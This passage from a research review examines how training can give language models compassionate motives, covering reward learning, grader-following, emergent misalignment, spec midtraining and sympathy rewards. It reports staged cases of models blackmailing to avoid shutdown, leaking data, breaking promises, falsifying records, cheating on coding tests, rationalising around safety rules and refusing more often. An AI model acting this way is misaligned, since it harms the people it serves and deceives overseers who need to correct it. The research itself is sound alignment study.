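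Developers train today's chatbots with behaviourist rewards, yet the chatbots behave well and don't appear to be plotting anything. This seems to count against Byrnes's argument, but he replies that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes them relatively little. They get most of their abilities from pretraining, and developers limit how far the later training can alter them. He says his argument applies to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he thought it didn't. He worries more about training on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests, because models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He thinks more of this training gradually dilutes the good behaviour that came from pretraining.

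This concession matters to anyone who wants a compassionate chatbot. If a model gets its kindness mainly from human writing, reward only has to avoid damaging that motive, not create it. Byrnes also allows for some rewards that respond to an agent's thoughts.

### Reward that shapes without becoming the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target", contrary to the common assumption that an agent trained with rewards will come to want reward. He doesn't think that reinforcement learning generally produces reward optimisers, by which he means agents that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

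Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Someone who goes out for pizza is thinking about his friends, the way to the restaurant and the slice in front of him. When the pizza tastes good, those thoughts become more likely to guide him next time. He would start to care about reward itself mainly if he had been thinking about reward. In the same way, rewarding a robot for throwing away rubbish strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would lead it to care about the button and leave rubbish on the floor.

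Turner disputes the common reply that training, because it selects agents for getting high reward, must produce agents that want reward. He answers that evolution didn't make people want what it selected them for, as the example of contraception showed. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it.

His argument gives some hope for the care machine, because if it is responding to the woman's pain when it earns its reward, training will strengthen that response. But if it is responding to the noise, training will strengthen that instead. The CoinRun agents fit his account well, since they apparently learned to pursue neither reward nor the coin. He has a good case that training needn't produce a machine that pursues reward, but this doesn't make compassion the likely alternative.

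Turner and Byrnes disagree less than they might seem to. Byrnes's argument requires only that the machine sometimes gains from neglecting the woman and that training strengthens whatever led it to do so. The machine needn't want reward. Much depends on whether it ever tries neglecting her. The mathematical proofs that a learner will find the highest-scoring behaviour assume that it explores thoroughly, and Turner notes that real agents don't. A person who foresees addiction avoids cocaine and so never receives the reward that would change him. A machine that already cared about the woman might likewise never neglect her. The order of training could therefore matter a great deal, because compassion would have a better chance if it came before the rewards that might undermine it.

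In 2025, Turner acknowledged a gap in his argument. He had asked why an agent would think about reward early in training, when it could just as well think about the colour of the walls. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before their reinforcement learning starts, and he now accepts that human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward. He says the question is empirical.

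### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader, the automated process that scores its work, or the people it is supposed to serve. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers made the two conflict by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the model on machine-written memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

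Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The researchers used snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. Much of the late snapshot's honesty thus seems to have depended on what it had learned would score well.

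These snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so they aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. But the same pattern appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The effect also varied between models. Højmark and colleagues found that, on one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b without training in cheating on coding tests and 86 with it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

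Released models show weaker signs of this. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3 reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during its reinforcement learning, and that later alignment training did not eliminate this. On an impossible coding task, the share of attempts with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model now behaved well for better reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. In samples of ordinary use, they confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

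Højmark and colleagues also review evidence that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of the model being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This awareness is compatible with compassion, since a kind nurse can also know that an inspector is on the ward. The results for Claude Fable 5 are more informative, because suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

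### Rewarding good traits, and rewarding their opposite

Rewarding good behaviour in some situations can also improve behaviour in very different ones. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. Compared with a model trained for the same amount on only the usual data, this model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Another version, whose added conversations were all about health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones about deception and cheating on coding tasks.

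The gains came from rewarding beneficial behaviour. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. The model rewarded for beneficial behaviour refused more requests, 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, but it did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused. It also improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that drew on real users' conversations, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

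This is good evidence that rewards can produce something broader than a list of learned responses. It is weaker evidence of compassion, because a model would improve similarly if it had learned that graders like kindness and acted as if a grader might always be present. Jagadeesh and colleagues could help to distinguish these explanations by changing what their model believes about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

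Even if a developer instils good motives, later rewards may undo them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of principles that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests in a particular format. In a model without the training in principles, the share of test requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of reinforcement learning. The share for the model trained in principles was 60% after the same number of steps, but by 120 steps the two models' shares were about equal. Rewarding the model for following the principles on other requests at the same time slowed the change but did not stop it.

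The models trained in principles retained them after the rewards. Their written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. One such argument was that a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon". The training in principles also still had some effect on behaviour. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models trained in principles cheated only about half as often as the original on written tasks of a different kind.

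Khursheed and colleagues studied one small model and used deliberately artificial rewards, so their figures are weak evidence of how quickly a larger model would change. Realistic rewards can also conflict with compassion. A care machine rewarded more for short visits might keep its rule about never ignoring pain but conclude, on busy nights, that the woman was only restless.

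## Teaching language models the reasons behind the behaviour

Examples and rewards show a model what to do but not why. Before showing the care machine any examples of good care, a developer could train it on articles explaining that carers go to crying patients because pain is bad for the person who has it, not because crying disturbs the ward. If the explanation worked, the machine would also go to the woman on the silent night, although no example covered that case.

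Several groups tried something like this in 2025 and 2026. They kept the behaviour in the examples the same or nearly so, changed the reason for it, and observed the models in situations unlike the examples.

### The same code, with and without an excuse

In one of the best-known experiments on bad behaviour, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models in 2025 on requests for computer code. In each example, the assistant answered with insecure code, which an attacker could exploit, although the user hadn't asked for it and got no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

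Betley's group also made two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second set contained the same answers as the original, the difference must have come from the requests. Betley's group suggested that a well-meaning assistant could have given those answers to a teacher, which would explain why training on them did not make the model malicious.

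People judge an act partly by the reason for it. We would think badly of a mechanic who fitted faulty brakes to a customer's car, but not of one who fitted them to a practice car so that trainees could find the fault. Models similarly seem to learn from examples what sort of assistant would act that way, as well as how to act. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach compassion by example, but kind replies could teach the wrong lesson if the context makes them look like flattery or salesmanship.

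Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the effect into a technique. They first fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code examples, and the model trained on them showed much less emergent misalignment once the instruction was removed.

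They argue that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, the model needs to change little to produce it, so training pushes the model less towards speaking Spanish in general. In support of this, they found that an instruction works only if it describes the unwanted behaviour. A similarly worded one that described the model only as writing code for users had no effect. The security class seems to protect models in the same way, by explaining the insecure code in advance.

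The protection can be incomplete, however. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the class version and then asked it ordinary questions. It gave almost no misaligned answers when the questions were asked on their own, but an average of 7.1% were misaligned when the questions came inside a message about preparing materials for a class. Asked about gender roles, for example, it once said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no such answers with or without the message, and the older GPT-4o showed no clear effect. In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent reason had confined some of the bad behaviour to conversations that resembled the training, where ordinary tests would miss it.

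### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In the code experiments, each request included the reason. A developer can also give a model the reason beforehand through synthetic document training, which is training on machine-written articles, reports or stories about how an AI thinks and behaves. The model learns from these documents as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining. Researchers often call this stage midtraining when it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

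Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave and why. They first tried the method on a deliberately trivial subject, cheese. In their fine-tuning conversations, an assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like cheap, easy-to-find things, because they like American things, or because they like cream cheese.

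Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

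Copies that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations showed the pro-American values less strongly than the second copy did, so its values evidently came from the documents and the conversations together. The examples in the conversations, like the care developer's incomplete list, left open many ways to treat new cases, and the documents influenced which of them the model adopted.

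### Applying the method to misconduct

Li and colleagues then tried a more serious test, where a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. For this test, they wrote a spec that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

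The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, quite unlike the email task. With both the documents and the examples, the rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in the model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included the assistant's private reasoning, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

Much of this advantage may be that the models need less data. When Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, the models trained on the documents stayed ahead, and on Qwen2.5-32B they needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. On Qwen3-32B, however, ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning eventually caught up. Misconduct on the test approached zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show whether any difference remained.

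### Explained values or more rules

If reasons help, a spec that explains its rules should work better than one that only states them. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third, as long as the second, divided each rule into many more specific ones. Both longer specs reduced misconduct.

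The two did differ on one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. The table shows the share of cases where this happened.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules divided into more specific ones | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with the values explained | 2% | 0% |

This is some evidence for explanations, because we would expect it if learning a rule's purpose made a model less likely to rationalise breaking the rule. A nurse who knows what call bells are for would also respond to a patient who shouts, but one told only to "answer every call bell" might not. However, a longer list of rules also helped, so better behaviour in new situations doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the reasons. It may just have learned more about what its developer wants.

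Khursheed and colleagues, whose work on damaging rewards came up earlier, found no such advantage. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution with the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, one said that the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four from a rule about supporting America. When asked to explain their choices, the model told to follow assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with the American rationale cited benefits to America, so both had learned their reasons well enough to give them. But after training that rewarded harmful answers, all three models were about equally harmful, and they argued their way around the harm rule about equally often.

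One possible explanation is the quality of the reason. In the American version, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Avoiding harm is then a means of keeping that trust, so the model has little reason to refuse a harmful request that nobody will hear about. Li and colleagues instead explained what each rule was for. The studies also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules, and Khursheed and colleagues put each constitution through character training only once. Neither study compared a reason that mentions the victim's interests with one that doesn't, the comparison that matters most for compassion.

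### Right actions and the reasoning behind them

A developer can also put the reasons into the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured misconduct in three kinds of honeypot, or staged temptation, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

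They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very similar to the one in the test. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new examples with an extra instruction for the assistant to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and respect society's rules. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model saw only the resulting replies. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but in the new one it was more likely to discuss why. Fine-tuning on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%.

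The researchers got the same improvement from conversations much less like the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant replies thoughtfully, in line with Claude's constitution. They needed only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice, compared with about 85 million tokens of the staged temptations. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. It apparently applied what it learned from advising users to dilemmas of its own.

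Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results support this, but the examples with more reasoning also differed in other ways. To produce the advice, for instance, Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the replies' judgement, tone and detail as well as their reasons. The researchers got similar results when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 examples each. This rules out the number of examples as the explanation, but their quality could still have made a difference.

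The reasons the model learned to give are also not especially compassionate. In one test after the advice training, it considered using an executive's affair to stop him from shutting it down. It rejected this as a violation of his privacy and a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and argued that an AI willing to blackmail people to survive ought to be shut down. It noted that the emails could destroy his marriage, but its reasons were mostly about principles and its proper role. This is more like the dutiful nurse than the compassionate one, though a sense of duty works well enough for preventing blackmail.

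Anthropic also used synthetic documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably that described the characters' thoughts and feelings. The documents together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A story can show that a character comforts someone because she feels sorry for him, which a transcript of her words might not reveal. But Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories caused the drop, and think that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have been enough.

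### How little it takes to override a reason

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to these results. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which shares out the work by rules that never mention price, or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about clerks who followed one policy or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same crew.

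With a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, this worked as Li and colleagues would have predicted. When the two policies later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about cheapness chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. These came to a few thousand lines, compared with 190 million tokens of documents, but they reduced how often the charter model followed the charter to 13%, and how often the other model chose the cheapest crew to 46%.

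In conversation, the charter model had hardly changed. It could still state the charter's clauses, and about as often as before, it said it preferred following rules to making a profit. Asking about its motives would not have revealed that it was hiring the cheapest crew.

The researchers also made the charter's choice of crew increasingly expensive, much as Batson's group made Elaine's shocks more severe. As the price rose, the model without the contrary examples kept following the charter, while the model with them abandoned it more often. This kind of test is more informative than asking a model what it values, because it shows how much the model will give up for a value.

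Descriptions alone also had a limited effect. The charter had seven clauses that could decide a choice, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. Documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without working through any cases. So a developer can expect an essay on compassion to help the care machine in situations she can't demonstrate, but not reliably.

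Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In a version of the experiment with another model, the documents raised adherence to the charter by 34% after fine-tuning on examples but by only 8% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers let the model reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then hired the cheap crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

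Baines and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' email experiment and found a similarly low rate of misconduct with the full method, which makes the original result more credible. But when they replaced 2% of the good examples with ones that contradicted the spec, misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still gave some protection, since a model trained without them reached 65% with the same share of contradictory examples. With 20% contradictory examples, misconduct reached 67% even with the documents, the same rate as before any of this training.

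Other evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found, according to Baines and colleagues, that the effects tended to disappear when developers went on to train a model to reason. The results may differ partly because the later training rewarded different things. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Khursheed and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why character training lasted in some earlier studies but broke down in their own, where the rewards opposed it.

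### Training a model to care about animals

Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh, of the research organisation Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, tried to teach language models compassion itself. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they focused on compassion for animals partly because developers rarely train models to care about them, which makes the effect of new training easier to see.

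The researchers generated about 2,500 documents, including policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, that portray attention to animals' welfare as normal and beneficial. For comparison, they made a similar number of question-and-answer examples in which an assistant replies compassionately to a question about an animal. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set.

To measure the result, Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote a benchmark called ANIMA, short for Animal Norms In Moral Assessment. It has 26 questions, many of which don't mention welfare. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a marine biologist has found small, glowing creatures called Klyr and wonders whether to bring dozens of them back to the lab. Another AI model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply, such as whether the answer considers the animals' interests,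 proposes realistic ways to reduce harm and admits uncertainty. A model that refuses to discuss the foxes scores badly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked how well the judge agrees with human experts.

The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%, even though the benchmark itself consists of questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute this result to the format alone. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, about 27 times as much as the second model's 0.19 million. This is partly because the documents were much longer, and partly because the second model learned only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The two sets also differed in content.

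They did check whether leading questions explained the difference. Many of their training questions were leading, such as one asking whether yaks on organic farms were more likely to suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment". When they reworded the questions neutrally, the model trained on documents still did better, by 7 percentage points. This makes leading questions a less likely explanation, but it doesn't correct for the amount of text.

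Then they fine-tuned both models on general examples unrelated to animals, of the sort that developers use to make a model follow instructions.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Most of the advantage was gone after 2,500 examples, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Commercial developers use far more fine-tuning data than this, though they could also use far more documents.

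The last column is easier to interpret than the scores. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and the second model gained ten points from training unrelated to animals. The untuned version of Llama scored about 10% on ANIMA, and general fine-tuning alone raised this to between 17% and 20%. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions, so a higher score needn't mean more compassion.

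Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested the documents' content more fairly in a separate experiment with a matched control. They used the same procedure to produce documents about urban density, trained another copy of the model on them, and then gave both copies about 5,000 unrelated examples. The copy trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, against 44.8% for the copy trained on the urban density documents. Since the same procedure produced both sets of documents, their subject probably made the difference. This result also suggests that the earlier tie at 5,000 examples doesn't mean the compassion training had worn off completely. Both models in the tied comparison had learned about caring for animals, and both may have kept some of that learning.

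The animal documents never mentioned humans, yet the model trained on them also showed more compassion for people than the urban-density model did. The difference was statistically significant, and remained so after further fine-tuning, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh don't give the scores. The human-compassion part of the test had only about five questions, including one from someone who was tired of a homeless person asking for money outside the office and wanted it to stop. Some of the models were also so lightly trained that their answers often turned into gibberish. The result is a promising sign, but not strong evidence, that the training taught something more general than concern for particular animals.

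The animal model did significantly worse than the urban-density model at giving realistic, practical recommendations, a result that fits less well with compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wonder whether the model tended to avoid questions where animals might come to harm. Compassion includes wanting to help, so a model that only avoids the subject is more like a distressed onlooker who leaves the room.

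### Is kindness to animals good for business?

The animal documents also give an odd reason for compassion, that it makes institutions more efficient and innovative. Brazilek and Tidmarsh told the model that wrote the documents to "reference recent research showing welfare considerations improve outcomes" and to include realistic statistics. In a sample memo, a park in Singapore displaces fewer foxes and attracts more pollinators, and nearby farms get better harvests. The documents present concern for welfare as something that competent institutions naturally have, and by design they never state that anyone should care about animals.

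If a model took this reason seriously, it would learn to value animals' welfare as a means, much as the business executive supported bicycle paths to improve his image. It could lose interest in the foxes if someone showed that removing them cruelly was better for the harvest. If documents can determine whether a model extends its taste in cheese to affordability or to America, as in the cheese experiment, then documents that praise compassion for its results might teach a model to care about the results.

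Brazilek and Tidmarsh want the model to treat compassion as part of doing a job well rather than as a rule imposed from outside, and they think explicit moral instruction would teach it to repeat moral phrases. They accept that kindness and efficiency must conflict at some point, but argue that people often assume a conflict where there isn't one. Some of their documents contain a different message, that empathy for other creatures comes naturally to an AI whose developers have taught it to be honest, helpful and harmless. A model could learn from this that an assistant like itself feels for animals, whatever the effect on crop yields. Documents that linked compassion to AI in this way raised ANIMA scores more than documents that didn't mention AI.

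ANIMA can't show which lesson the model learned. Its dimension on minimising harm measures whether an answer offers kinder alternatives when they involve "little additional cost". A model motivated by the foxes' welfare and one motivated by the city's efficiency would both recommend a cheap, humane way to move the foxes. Their recommendations would differ if the humane way were expensive and didn't benefit the city.

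Brazilek and Tidmarsh's other tests come a little closer, but the results conflict. In some questions, the model's supposed engineers offered to improve one of its abilities if it gave up some compassion. In one analysis, the animal model seemed more likely than the urban-density model to refuse such deals. But it was also more likely to refuse the reverse, giving up ability to gain compassion, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse any change to itself. When offered ten points of mathematical reasoning for two points of compassion, the animal model and the baseline model both refused only about 20% of the time.

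### From better behaviour to a better motive

Li and colleagues say informally that they want models to do "the right thing for the right reasons". Learning the reasons and then behaving well in new situations doesn't establish that a model has achieved this, because good behaviour supports one explanation only to the extent that the other explanations made it less likely. Suppose a compassionate model would pass a test 90% of the time, and a model that had merely learned in detail what compassionate assistants do would pass 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of compassion by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If kindness required such a large sacrifice that the second model would pass only 30% of the time, while the compassionate model still passed 90% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 3.

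Most of the tests in these studies are the weaker kind. Adding more specific rules to a spec also improved behaviour, and Jagadeesh and colleagues used rewards to get improvements well outside the training domains, without first training the model on documents about reasons. A better motive is therefore only one of several things that can make a model generalise better. What a model says about its reasons is also weak evidence, as the charter model showed when it kept praising the charter. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what it believes itself than when they asked what Claude believes.

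A motive that later training can remove may still have been real. People's concern for others can also fade after years in a callous workplace, and we don't usually conclude that they never cared. The 164 contrary examples changed the charter model's behaviour, but that doesn't prove the model was only pretending to care before. Even so, a developer can't count on the motive surviving later training.

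For a language model, learning to play a compassionate character may not be so different from becoming compassionate. If the model decides what to do by modelling someone who wants the woman's pain to end, and does this in every situation, even when nobody is watching or the kind action requires a sacrifice, then the state that guides it fits this report's definition of a motive. If it plays the character only in conversations that resemble its training, as the models with the class excuse behaved badly only when a question resembled those in their training, then something else determines when the character appears.

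Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by writing two sets of documents that recommend the same treatment of animals, one because it brings good results and the other because suffering is bad for the animal. After fine-tuning one model on each set in the same way, they could give both models choices in which kindness to an animal requires larger and larger sacrifices and benefits nobody else. If the first model stopped choosing kindness early and the second did not, the models would have learned more from the documents than a list of kind acts. The second model might still be acting out of duty, or from a wish to be the sort of assistant the documents described, and researchers would need other tests or evidence from inside the model to find out.

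## Making another's suffering part of the agent's own reward

Documents, examples and scores all rely on training to produce the motive. Steven Byrnes, who made the argument about undetected neglect, would rather build the reaction itself. He thinks human compassion comes from one part of the brain's reward system, and he has spent years trying to work out what code would do the same in an AI. His proposal is for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. This AI would learn continuously from reward, as he believes the brain does, and its programmers could write any reward function they liked. The proposal applies only loosely to today's language models.

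### From a thought to a desire

Byrnes explains the mechanism in *Social drives 1* (2025). He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system with dozens of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. By reward he means a signal inside the brain, such as the one triggered when a mouse eats cheese, rather than the cheese itself. Thinking can also trigger reward signals. Someone who realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels a reward at that moment, although nothing around him has changed.

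Sympathy reward is the reward or punishment an agent gets when it thinks that someone it cares about feels good or bad. Suppose a woman at work remembers that her mother is in hospital. On Byrnes's account, roughly the following happens.

1. The thought of her mother activates a signal that marks it as a thought about a person. Byrnes calls this the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
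2. Her brain reads her mother's apparent feeling. "She is in pain" partly overlaps with "I am in pain", so the thought sets off a faint version of the daughter's reaction to pain of her own.
3. An innate friend-or-enemy setting fixes the sign. A friend's pain brings punishment, and an enemy's pain brings reward.
4. Her bodily arousal, which tracks how important the other person seems, makes the punishment larger or smaller.
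5. The punishment arrives and she feels bad. If she then hears that the painkillers are working, she feels relief.
6. Learning gives credit to whatever she was thinking just before the relief. "Mother is comfortable" comes to seem good in itself, and so becomes a desire.

The second step comes from an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), where Byrnes calls it a transient empathetic simulation. It is as quick and involuntary as recognising a chair. Envy and schadenfreude depend on it as much as compassion does, so it is not kind in itself.

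An egoist could object that the daughter helps only to end her own punishment. Byrnes can answer by distinguishing reward from desire, much as Turner does with the pizza. The punishment shapes her desires, but she comes to want her mother's comfort. Byrnes adds that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Anything else that stops the punishment can become attractive in the same way.

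Most of this is conjecture, and the theory has little direct support. One reader admired the essay but couldn't tell whether its explanations all came from one consistent model. The reader suggested experiments, such as measuring people's facial muscles while they think of a rival first with admiration and then with blame. Byrnes acknowledged that he could easily explain either result, because too many steps lie between his proposed circuit and anything a psychologist can measure.

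### Why imagined suffering has to count

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why the reward must respond to thoughts. A brain can have an inborn detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has just crawled behind the sofa, because no fixed pattern of light corresponds to a hidden spider. If only visible spiders brought punishment, the hidden spider would also seem frightening at first, since the two situations are alike. But no punishment would follow, so the brain would learn to tell them apart, and anyone who saw a spider could feel better by shutting their eyes.

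A care machine could unlearn its concern in the same way. Suppose it receives a reward of −1 whenever it sees the woman in pain, and the thought of her in pain in the next room starts with a learned value of −0.8. Each time the machine has this thought, learning moves the value a fifth of the way towards the reward it then receives. If that reward is always zero, the value shrinks to about −0.09 after ten such thoughts, and the machine has little concern left for a patient it can't see.

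Byrnes's solution lets the system generalise before the reward as well as after it. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to go with a visible spider, and its prediction is enough to trigger a real punishment. If the thought of the woman next door brings a reward of −0.8 every time, the thought's learned value stays at −0.8. On the silent night, the machine's belief that she was in pain would trigger the punishment. A behaviourist reward can't do this, because it doesn't depend on the machine's beliefs.

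### Finding suffering inside the machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes lists three things that an AI would need:

- concepts that correspond to human emotions, with labels that the reward function can read;
- some way to make sure that the AI uses these concepts when it notices or thinks about people;
- a link from those thoughts to reward and punishment.

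The hardest part is identifying which of the AI's internal patterns represents another's suffering. A programmer might want to write "if she is suffering, subtract 1", but an AI that learns from experience forms its own concepts and stores them among an enormous number of unlabelled patterns. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Evolution had to solve it too, since genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a particular friend or insult.

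Goslings illustrate one solution. Byrnes suggests that between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude image detector in the gosling's brain trains a learning circuit to recognise whatever is in view as its mother. The training then stops, and the gosling follows whatever it has learned to recognise. In nature this is nearly always the mother, but goslings raised without her have followed boots and boxes.

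Byrnes considers three ways to get the labels for an AI. Programmers could give the AI humanlike emotions, so that it could recognise other people's feelings by their similarity to its own. They could have it watch a lot of video, hoping that it forms concepts of emotion to predict what people do, and then find those concepts in its network and label them. Or they could write the concepts by hand. He suspects that writing them by hand makes little sense, because a concept of distress consists mostly of its links to faces, voices and situations, which the AI has to learn. He leans towards labelling what the AI has learned from video. Any of these methods would be easier with a detailed account of how human emotions and moods work, which nobody has.

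He is less worried about the other two requirements. Existing software can detect faces and speech, so programmers could use it to identify when the AI is attending to a person and make that attention mildly rewarding. Videos of people would then provide input for the sympathy reward.

But a developer who did all this would have written another input-output mapping, this time from thoughts to rewards. It is better than a list of actions because it can assign different rewards to "she is quiet and comfortable" and "she is quiet and in pain", even when the room looks and sounds the same. The developer still has to decide which thoughts count as thoughts of suffering. A mourner may want to grieve, and a patient may cry from relief. As with Hibbard's smiles, different rules could fit every labeled example and still classify these cases differently.

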